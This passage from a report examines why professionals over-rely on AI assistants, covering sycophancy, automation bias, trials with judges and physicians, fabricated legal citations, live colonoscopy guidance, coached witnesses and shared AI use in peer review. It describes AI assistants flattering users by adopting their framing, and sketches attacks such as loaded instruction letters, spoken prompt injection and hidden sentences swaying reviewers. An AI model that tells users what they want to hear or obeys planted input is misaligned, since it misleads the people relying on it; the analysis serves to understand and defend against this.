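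A flattering assistant is also slanted, but the direction depends on who is asking. Suttle and Lillis blamed this sycophancy for some models dropping their own earlier decisions. A likely cause, which Danry and colleagues mention, is that developers train their models on people's feedback. If people give better ratings to answers that match their beliefs, the training rewards agreeing with them even when they are wrong.

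Suppose an engineer preparing an expert report on a cracked house asks an AI assistant to explain why the cracks point to subsidence. It returns four tidy paragraphs about soil and foundations. If she had asked what could have caused the cracks, it might also have mentioned a badly built extension. She then writes in her report that a separate AI analysis supports her opinion, although the assistant took that opinion from her question.

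Flattery in this sense means agreeing with the user and has little to do with compliments. Fan and colleagues tested an openly sycophantic style, with phrases such as "Great question!", and in most subjects people trusted it less than a neutral style. That distrust gives the engineer little protection, because her assistant agreed with her without praise, in the neutral, expert tone that participants trusted most.

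An outsider could exploit this without tampering with the assistant. The lawyer who hires the engineer can build the desired conclusion into his letter of instruction and hope that she pastes the letter into her assistant. A search for hidden text or false statements would find nothing, because the letter would contain neither. The engineer could test the assistant's answer by asking it to explain why the cracks do not point to subsidence. If it returned four equally tidy paragraphs, she would know that its first answer was very weak evidence about the house.

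## Why professionals accept wrong output

The engineer could test her assistant with one more question, but she would first have to suspect that something was wrong. *Over-reliance* means accepting an assistant's wrong output when the person could have known better. Much of it comes from automation bias, which can lead people to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or their own correct view.

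### How trust builds up

Over-reliance often starts with a shortage of time. The 1,559 Pakistani trial judges studied in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) decided an average of 115 cases a month and had another 143 pending. One of the judges said the AI assistant could give the crux of a ten-page precedent in seconds, according to *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), Telkom University's repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. Reading the ten pages to check the answer would use up the time saved.

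Users with a high workload may also focus on the tasks they must do by hand and neglect the automated ones, so they notice errors later, according to a review by Romeo and Conti quoted in Stetson University's column *Why Does My Lawyer Brain Defer to AI?* The column also describes a lawyer who had never cross-examined an expert on how abused children behave and asked an AI tool to suggest questions. People new to a field most need such help but are least able to recognise a bad suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its answers become harder to check.

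Checking an AI system seems less necessary when it has been right before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

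An attacker who tampers with a single file gets the benefit of a record that the assistant built up in hundreds of ordinary cases.

Fluent prose may add to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that the confident language of generative models makes this bias more likely, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly. The experiments on adversarial explanations are consistent with this idea.

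Professionals may also accept wrong output because they fear blame for overriding the machine. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), a digest of research for the French data protection authority, notes that diverging from an algorithm can seem risky if others hold the algorithm responsible for the decision. Officials can point to the system if they follow a wrong recommendation, but they have to explain the mistake alone if they override a correct one. Barot cites bank employees who formally decided on loans but never contested the credit score supplied by the German company SCHUFA. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the score itself as an automated decision.

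### Forgetting what was likely beforehand

*Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues) describes over-reliance as a form of *base rate neglect*. A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the evidence in a particular case. People who neglect it judge by the new evidence alone, which here is the AI's answer.

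Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two:

p(H | E) = recall × p(H) / [recall × p(H) + FPR × p(not H)]

H is a hypothesis, such as "this document is a forgery", and E is the AI system's suggestion that H is true. The base rate is p(H). Recall is the share of forgeries that the system flags, and FPR is its false positive rate.

Suppose a court receives 1,000 documents, 20 of them forged. Its tool flags 90% of the forgeries and 10% of the genuine documents, so it flags 18 forgeries and 98 genuine documents. A flagged document therefore has only about a 16% chance of being forged. A judge who ignores the base rate might put the chance at 90%. She might be confusing the share of forgeries that the tool flags with the share of flagged documents that are forged. Or she might be assuming, without noticing, that forged and genuine documents are equally common.

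In this account, the base rate stands for all the background knowledge a person brings to the machine's answer. The judge in the overtime case may know from experience that supervisors usually notice when their staff work late. If the assistant tells her that the record contains no sign that the supervisor noticed, her experience is a reason to check the exhibits.

Learning that a system is unreliable may not change people's behaviour. In experiments that Mikhaylova and colleagues cite, people who encountered an unreliable system became less confident but accepted its suggestions as often as before.

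The formula suits yes-or-no answers better than summaries, because nobody has measured the recall of a two-page timeline. Mikhaylova and colleagues also present their account as a proposal and suggest building a prototype to test it. The formula is still useful for thinking about attacks. If an assistant makes a serious error in 5% of cases, a judge may reasonably trust an ordinary summary. In the invented court system described earlier, however, an attack changed the output 40% of the time. When a party has millions at stake and has supplied the documents itself, the average error rate is a poor starting point for deciding whether to trust the summary.

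### Two measures of reliance

Mikhaylova and colleagues point out that matching reliance to accuracy, a common rule for relying on AI, isn't enough. A person who follows a system that is right 80% of the time in about 80% of cases also has to know which of its answers are right. Two measures help to show whether they do. *Useful switching* is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to a correct AI answer. *Holding firm* is the share in which a person who was right keeps their answer against a wrong one. Both require researchers to record the person's answer before the AI gives its own.

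The following example is invented. People decide 100 cases, first alone and then with an assistant that is right in 80 of them.

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person starts right | 50 | 15 |
| Person starts wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong person switches to the correct AI answer | 24 | – |
| Right person keeps the correct answer against the AI | – | 6 |
| Correct at the end | 74 | 6 |

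When the AI is right, 24 of the 30 people who started with the wrong answer switch to the correct one, so useful switching is 80%. Everyone who started with the right answer and had the AI's agreement keeps it. Overall, correct answers rise from 65 to 80, and a hospital or court that measured only accuracy would be pleased with the assistant. But when the AI is wrong, only 6 of the 15 people who started with the right answer keep it, so holding firm is 40% and the other 60% give way.

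The usual measure of over-reliance would make this look less serious. According to Mikhaylova and colleagues, most experiments report the share of all cases in which people accept a wrong suggestion. If each case had only two possible answers, that share would be 14%, made up of the 9 people who gave way and the 5 who agreed with the AI from the start. The figure is low mainly because this AI is rarely wrong.

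An attacker can make an AI assistant give a wrong answer in a case that matters to him. Suppose he always succeeds, and people respond to the planted error as they do to ordinary ones. Someone who would have decided correctly 65% of the time without the assistant would then do so 26% of the time (65% × 40%). Attackers would have to reach about 28% of all cases before average accuracy fell back to 65%. Below that share, the court's decisions would still be better on average than before it had the assistant, but a litigant facing an attacker would be much worse off.

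Ignoring the assistant would protect that litigant, but at the cost of the 24 useful switches.

### Doctors with a faulty assistant

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three cases. The physicians were free to ignore the advice and use other resources. About 70% in both groups looked at the advice, according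 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group they were marking. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

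These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the cases with errors was about 23 points. That figure still includes physicians who never looked at the advice.

Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial measured the harm from errors in the advice and did not test whether a faulty assistant is worse than none. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk about the trial, mistakenly describes the comparison group as unassisted. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not make physicians immune to errors in the advice.

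Another study did have a baseline without AI. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below that baseline in a simulated diagnostic task. It also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This presumably refers to odds, because accuracy can only rise tenfold if it starts at 10% or less.

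*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* comes closest to the invented example because it compared 185 medical students' accuracy before and after they used AI. Average accuracy rose, but 26 students got worse while 65 improved. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had made them more accurate.

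Physicians can also make too little use of good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians a language model in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it, though this advantage may depend partly on how people worded their questions.

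### Judges with a language model

The trial by Mehmood and colleagues is the largest with judges so far. The researchers built JudgeGPT, an assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models, searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and uses footnotes to cite the passages it finds. They randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the assistant with training on how to use it and check its answers. Another 180 received the assistant with a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course.

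The assistant seems to have helped courts work faster. In the median district, about 20% of judges were assigned to the assistant and its training. The researchers estimate that courts in such a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly.

The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had the assistant and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other.

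These results are encouraging, but the researchers did not plant any wrong answers, so they could not measure how often judges would reject one. Appeals can reveal only errors that a losing party notices and has the means to challenge, and the researchers expect to wait several years for data on reversals. Comparing opinions also cannot reveal evidence that an opinion leaves out.

Telkom University reports that about a fifth of the judges' prompts went beyond research and editing. In these, judges asked for the best decision, for legal reasoning, or for an opinion to which they had contributed little. Targeted training reduced the share of inappropriate requests, but it also led judges to send about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 after the general course. The total number of such requests could therefore have risen.

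### Judges with a risk score

Studies of risk scores have found less deference. The only randomised field trial of these scores in court, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a score that estimated how likely a defendant was to miss court or commit another crime before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that decisions matched the score's recommendations 70% of the time and that the score did not significantly change the rate of mistaken predictions about reoffending.

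The trial had 1,891 cases, but *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) reports that it had only one judge. The Harvard Gazette (2024) also describes a single judge, who rejected 30% of the recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi refer to "judges", which makes the evidence sound broader than it is.

Agreement also overstates influence, because the judge would often have made the same decision without the score. Suppose she would have agreed with it in 60 of 100 cases without seeing it. If she agreed in 70 with the score in front of her, it changed her decision in 10 of the 40 cases where she would otherwise have disagreed, or 25%.

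Raji and Liu suggest that the trial's design may have made the judge less responsive to the score. She saw it only in even-numbered cases, and someone who wants to treat all defendants alike may ignore information available for only half of them. Judges might therefore rely on the score more if they saw it in every case. However, Raji and Liu based this argument on models and simulations, and some field evidence points the other way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which a sentencing tool's recommendations became less influential over time.

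Overriding a score can improve or worsen a decision. In a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they used information it lacked well, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse than the algorithm and were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. Stevenson and Doleac found that when judges departed from the recommendation, Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. A high override rate therefore shows that judges are willing to disagree with an algorithm, but not that they do so in the right cases.

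### Why people trust machines too much and too little

People seem to judge a machine more harshly once they have seen it make mistakes. Barot describes a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which participants chose between forecasts from an algorithm and from people. After seeing the algorithm make errors, they tended to prefer the human forecasts, even when those had up to twice the error rate. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the topic have found this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

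Distrust does not always protect experts from bad advice. In a study by Gaube and colleagues that Barot reviews, two groups of doctors with different expertise rated advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, though people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but bad advice made their diagnoses worse under either label. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed the advice because they had not yet formed their own view, whatever they thought of AI.

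This may explain why judges often reject scores, which they can compare with their own view of the case, while doctors accept wrong diagnoses. A judge may also learn later that someone with a low risk score has committed another crime. A doctor in an experiment receives a reasoned diagnosis while still working on the case and may never find out that it was wrong. A judge who reads a summary before opening the file is closer to the doctor's position. If this is right, the same judge could trust a risk score too little and a summary too much, although no study seems to have tested both on the same judges.

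Blame may also affect judges and other officials differently. A bank employee can blame a credit score for a bad decision, but a judge signs the order herself, and the public will hold her responsible if a defendant she released commits a serious crime. The risk of blame gives her a reason to override a score that recommends release, but less reason to check a timeline for missing evidence, because nobody will blame her for an omission they don't know about.

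An attacker could also exploit distrust. Raji and Liu mention the "alert fatigue" that many false alarms cause. A party who expected the court's software to flag a forged exhibit could deliberately cause this fatigue by filling the rest of the bundle with harmless oddities that set off the same alarm.

### How a false citation reaches a ruling

Researchers can plant an error in an experiment and count who accepts it. Court filings and rulings provide rougher evidence, in the form of citations fabricated by language models. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains an online database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, which had passed 500 entries by late 2025. It includes only errors that someone noticed, and it may be growing partly because courts now look for them.

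In *Lifetime Well LLC v. iBSpot.com Inc*, Kearney (2026), a federal judge in Pennsylvania, described how a set of false citations got past several people. A new law clerk at a New York firm used two LexisNexis AI research tools to prepare a motion. The senior lawyer, Yen-Yi Anderson, had three business days to file it. She asked the clerk to double-check the citations and signed after the clerk reassured her. Jeffrey Goldin, the local lawyer who had vouched for her to the court, signed without reading the cases.

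The opposing side noticed one false quotation, but the judge's staff found eight problems, including misquotations and authorities that did not support the points the lawyers cited them for. When Anderson later asked about the sources, the clerk gave her a spreadsheet explaining each one. At least two AI detectors rated those explanations as entirely AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but if they were right, the clerk had used an AI tool to justify research that the tool itself had produced.

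The two lawyers relied on the clerk, and the clerk relied on the software, so their signatures added almost no protection. If all three had checked independently, each with a 50% chance of catching an error, only one error in eight would have got past them. The opposing lawyers did check for themselves, but still reported only one of the problems.

Anderson told the court that the deadline had been very challenging and that the clerk had used AI without the firm's knowledge. Kearney held that neither point excused her, because a lawyer who signs a filing must check it personally rather than rely on a trusted subordinate. He fined Anderson but not Goldin, and ordered both to send his decision to professional organisations as a warning. He noted that violations continue even though courts routinely impose penalties of $1,000 to $10,000. Such penalties give lawyers a reason to check their filings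 but don't relieve the time pressure.

A Georgia judge accepted fabricated citations too, in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025). A wife had asked the trial court to reopen her divorce, and the judge refused in an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted and that relied on two fictitious cases. When the wife pointed this out on appeal, the lawyer responded with a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were bogus. The Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected that an AI tool had produced the false citations but could not establish this. Busy courts often ask the winning side to draft the order, so a judge can sign an order containing a party's errors without using an AI assistant herself.

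False material can also come from the court's own staff. The two federal judges who acknowledged AI errors in 2025, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, had both withdrawn the orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out the mistakes. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley, they explained that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. They said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

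## Advice given while a person is acting

The two federal judges could withdraw their faulty orders because lawyers had time to read them and object. But advice given to someone in the middle of a task often takes effect before anyone else sees it.

Suppose an emergency dispatcher takes a call about a man who has collapsed, and an AI assistant listening in suggests that he is having a seizure. She has seconds to decide what to ask next, and she is also calming the caller and typing an address, so she has little attention left to question the suggestion. If she starts from it, she will ask about epilepsy and may not ask whether he is breathing normally, which could reveal a cardiac arrest. Unless the software saves what it displayed, nobody can tell afterwards whether the mistake began with her or with the assistant.

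Hearings and negotiations usually allow more time. A judge can adjourn or ask for written argument, and a negotiator can ask to sleep on an offer. But the other side can take that time away, for instance by making an offer that expires in ten minutes.

### When a check is worth the time

A check is worth making when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the cost of checking.

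Suppose an assistant is wrong 4% of the time, an error takes 500 minutes to put right, and a check takes 10 minutes and finds 80% of the errors. Checking then saves an average of 0.04 × 0.8 × 500 = 16 minutes, six more than it takes. Someone at a desk can make that check, but a person who must act within three minutes can't, however much time it would save.

There may still be time for a shorter check. With the same p and L, a two-minute check is worthwhile if it finds more than 10% of errors, because 0.04 × 0.1 × 500 = 2. A nurse can read a dose back to a colleague in far less than two minutes.

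Divided attention lowers d, the share of errors that a check finds. The ten-minute check breaks even only if it finds half of the errors. Someone checking while talking to a patient might find 30%, which reduces the benefit to 6 minutes, less than the check takes. The formula also overstates the benefit, because it assumes that finding an error prevents the whole loss. A surgeon who finds the error after the first incision has already caused part of the harm.

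An attack raises the risk, p, without the user's knowledge. If p were 40%, as in the invented court system, the same ten-minute check would be worth 160 minutes. A lawyer who still thinks the risk is 4% may skip the check when time is short, so an attacker benefits from handing over the doctored document just before the hearing.

### Live image guidance in colonoscopy

Researchers have studied live guidance closely in colonoscopy, where a doctor moves a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the video live and marks anything that looks like a polyp, usually by drawing a box around it. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

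AI assistance during colonoscopy often helps doctors find adenomas. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of examinations with AI and 46.6% without. But ReachMD reports that a German trial in private practices, which analysed 914 patients, found no significant improvement.

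Doctors also remove more harmless growths when they use AI. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports an increase of 11% to 39% and notes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths. Another review, *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, warns that the extra removals may bring costs and anxiety without preventing cancer. In many of these cases the software has correctly pointed to a polyp, but the doctor still has to decide within moments whether to remove it.

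*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, separates automation bias, which acts in the moment, from *skill reallocation*, which takes much longer. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other things. Van de Sande and colleagues do not think this is harmful in itself, but it becomes unsafe if a hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or misleading.

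Live guidance may also change how doctors look at the screen. In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the picture when AI was on, and the doctors mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. If so, a missing mark is more dangerous than a false one, because the doctor can inspect and reject a false mark, but a missing mark is as hard to notice as the email missing from the judge's timeline.

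### Performance without AI after regular use

Budzyń and colleagues studied how 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked without AI after getting used to it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those without it in the three months after.

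The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

After the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, 2.9 points more than in examinations without it. A trial that began in this period would therefore have shown a benefit from AI, even though the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that published trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI for this reason. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between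 patients.

Factors other than the doctors' skills could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not adjust for. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against blaming AI alone. Budzyń and two co-authors wrote in reply to the letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

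Newer studies have not confirmed the loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues analysed 4,712 examinations from three years at a Japanese centre where half the examination rooms had AI.

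| Study | Examinations without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before AI arrived, then on days when it was off | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Before AI arrived, then after its removal | 28.3%, then 27.2% (no significant change) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | Before AI arrived, then after its removal | 31.9%, then 36.3% (no significant change) |
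| Okumura and colleagues | In rooms without AI over three years | Did not decline |

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss of attention might therefore be real but disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Japanese result counts somewhat against this, since doctors there also kept using AI and their unassisted detection did not decline. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve with practice, which could hide a loss. The Norwegian study is also limited because some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14).

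The case for a lasting loss of skill is weak so far, but even a temporary loss would matter to an attacker. It would lower d in the checking rule, because a doctor who has stopped searching carefully is less likely to see a polyp that the software failed to mark.

### Witnesses with a hidden coach

When a doctor follows a false box, the software has misled the person it was advising. A witness who receives secret advice knows where his answers come from, but the advice deceives the *fact-finder*, the judge or jury who decides what happened.

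A fact-finder takes testimony as the witness's own memory and judges it partly by whether the witness hesitates, contradicts himself, or remembers a detail that only someone present would know. Cross-examination tests him with questions he could not prepare for. A coach with the case file open during testimony can keep the witness's answers consistent, so that a false account sounds like an honest memory.

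Even accurate prompts deceive the court. Suppose an assistant reads the time sheets in the overtime case and shows the supervisor, on the inside of his glasses, that he left at six every evening. He then testifies to this as if he remembered it. The judge thinks his memory independently confirms the time sheets, but his testimony came from them.

The English High Court dealt with a coached witness in *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta Ltd* (2026). Laimonas Jakstys and a Lithuanian company claimed to own Oneta, a property company. Legal Futures' *High Court* quotes the judgment of Judge Agnello, who noticed that Jakstys paused a good deal before answering. He was testifying through an interpreter, which may have made the pauses less noticeable, because people expect a delay while the interpreter speaks.

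Sarah Walker, the barrister for the other side, heard interference coming from near the witness. She knew about smart glasses and asked whether he could take his off. The interpreter said she had heard the noise too. A few questions after he removed the glasses, a voice began to come from the phone inside his jacket. The judge had the phone and glasses handed to his solicitor, and the next day she had the video link to the hearing switched off.

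Jakstys denied that anyone had coached him. He said that ChatGPT had probably caused the voice and that his calls to a contact saved as "abra kadabra" were to a taxi driver. Three days after the incident, he reported that someone had robbed him of two phones. The judge believed neither the ChatGPT story nor the taxi story. The court had a photograph of the call log, which did not record what was said on the calls. The judge did not need to decide who the coach was.

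She rejected all of his evidence, found for the defendants and ordered the claimants to pay costs on the indemnity basis, which is more generous to the winning side. Solicitors Journal's *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta Limited* reports that her ruling of 11 March named another man as the company's lawful owner.

Jakstys may have relied on others for his evidence even before he was coached during his testimony. Clyde & Co's *The risks posed by smart gadgets to the integrity of oral evidence* (2026) reports that he could not answer satisfactorily on various matters, and that the judge concluded his written statements were not really his own evidence either. Others had prepared them in a language he said he could not read. A witness who knows his own story can usually expand on it, so follow-up questions can expose a coached witness even if nobody finds the device.

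The court caught Jakstys because his phone connection to a human coach made a noise. Saara Idelbi, a barrister quoted by Legal Futures, expects the next coach to be an AI system and warns that a court might not notice text on a lens or a voice in an earbud. She also says there are many stories of people without lawyers using a chatbot's voice mode in court to help them answer the judge. These accounts are anecdotal, and courts can't count the people they don't catch.

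In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, a Michigan case, eDiscovery Today (2026) reports that the plaintiff acknowledged using ChatGPT to help her answer questions in her deposition, the sworn questioning before a trial. According to EDRM (2026), the court told her that she could not use ChatGPT, any other AI platform or any other person to help her answer. This makes sense because help from either software or a person would replace her memory with something else. The court dismissed her case in April 2026 because she had repeatedly failed to hand over evidence and obey its orders, not because of ChatGPT.

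### An advocate reading from a phone

Lawyers do not testify, and colleagues may pass them notes during an argument. A judge can use a good legal point no matter who thought of it. Live AI advice to a lawyer therefore deceives the court less directly than advice to a witness, but it can still lead the court into error.

The Illinois lawyer Tom Applewhite consulted AI on his phone for almost every answer at a hearing in November 2026, according to an order by Judge Nancy Rosenstengel, which Raw Story's *'Almost entirely dependent'* (2026) relays from Reuters. She banned the practice in her court on 30 November. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) describes a ban on using AI platforms to formulate answers in real time, while *Judge blasts lawyer for using AI to guide responses during hearing* (Bilyk, 2026) describes a ban on using generative AI to guide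 or inform arguments during a hearing or trial. Under either description, lawyers could presumably still use AI to prepare beforehand.

A lawyer who gets a case name from a chatbot the night before a hearing has time to look it up. If he gets it while the judge is waiting for an answer, he has to repeat it unchecked or admit that he doesn't know. The judge can't check it on the spot either, and the other side may have to respond to a case that doesn't exist. Judges also ask questions at hearings to find out what a party concedes and how well its lawyer knows the record, and they learn little about either from an answer read off a screen.

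If the lawyer is badly prepared and the chatbot is right, a ban may cause his client to lose a point that she deserved to win. The judge could reduce that risk by letting him answer in writing a few days later, when he, the opponent and the court can all check the sources.

According to Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* (2026), Rosenstengel also asked AI agents to warn their users about the ban. If so, she openly put a message for AI systems in a court document, as Elliott had done secretly in Connecticut. The request can only work on a system that reads the order.

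### Interfering with live guidance

The coaches in these cases were helping the people they advised. An opponent could instead try to turn a live assistant against its user, and how hard this is depends on what input the assistant receives.

An assistant that listens to a negotiation hears both sides. For example, a supplier's negotiator might falsely say that both legal teams have already approved the limit on damages. The buyer's assistant transcribes the remark and, when the buyer asks what remains open, leaves the limit off the list. The remark would be a spoken form of prompt injection, or of the false statements that detectors missed in written contracts. The buyer also heard it and could object, but she may be relying on the assistant because she can't follow every sentence while thinking about the price.

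A colonoscopy assistant is harder for an outsider to manipulate because its input is video from inside the patient. Someone who wanted to suppress the box it draws around a possible polyp would probably need access to the software or to the connection between the camera and the screen. The attacker is therefore more likely to be a supplier or an intruder than the patient.

The colonoscopy studies don't show how doctors would respond to such an attack, because nobody in them deliberately hid a correct box or drew a false one. Hiding a box during a real examination could lead a doctor to miss a polyp that later becomes cancer. Researchers could avoid that risk by having doctors watch recorded examinations at normal speed, with some of the boxes removed, and counting the polyps they still find.

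## Peer review, expert panels and expert witnesses

Journals, funding agencies and courts try to protect themselves from one person's mistakes by asking several experts. A journal editor sends a manuscript to two or three peer reviewers, who each write a separate report. A grant panel combines its members' scores, and each side in a lawsuit can call its own expert witness. A tired reviewer may overlook a statistical flaw, but another reviewer probably won't be tired when reading the same page, and the editor can check the points on which their reports differ.

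Peer review, expert panels and expert witnesses depend on the experts making different mistakes to catch errors. If they all consult the same assistant, they may all miss the same flaw, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

### How many opinions a panel really has

Suppose n reviewers score a manuscript, their errors are typically the same size, and rho is the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. Rho is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the reviewers always err together. Averaging independent scores divides the error variance (the average squared error) by n. With correlated errors, the average keeps (1 + (n − 1) × rho) / n of a single reviewer's variance. The panel is therefore as precise as a smaller number of independent reviewers:

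Effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × rho)

For five reviewers and a rho of 0.5, this gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7.

| Reviewers | rho = 0 | rho = 0.2 | rho = 0.5 | rho = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1 |

Adding reviewers hardly helps once rho is high. At a rho of 0.5, even a thousand reviewers would count as fewer than two independent ones. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured rho for a panel that shares an assistant. Rho is above zero even for reviewers who don't use an assistant, because they learned from the same textbooks and may be impressed by the same famous names.

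Correlation also makes an attack easier. Suppose a hidden sentence has a 20% chance of reversing a reviewer's recommendation, and the editor follows the majority of five reviewers. If the reviewers use different assistants that fail independently, the sentence reverses at least three recommendations about 6% of the time. If all five rely on one assistant that gives them the same answer, the sentence reverses the majority 20% of the time.

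Reviewers of the same paper do sometimes use the same AI system. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* describes two Italian researchers, Giovanni Tripepi and Maria Fusaro, who submitted a paper to an international journal and received two identical reviews. Tripepi complained that both reviewers had evidently used the same AI system, and the editor agreed to disregard the reports and find new reviewers. The identical wording revealed the shared use, but a model often words its answers differently each time. If it had done so here, the editor would have seen two specialists who seemed to agree independently.

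The same article cites a survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, which found that more than half had used AI when judging papers. Of those, 59% used it to write their reports. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* cites an estimate that reviewers used AI help in at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Those reviews often recommended higher scores than reviews written without AI. If the assistants caused the higher scores, the reviewers who used them would share the same error.

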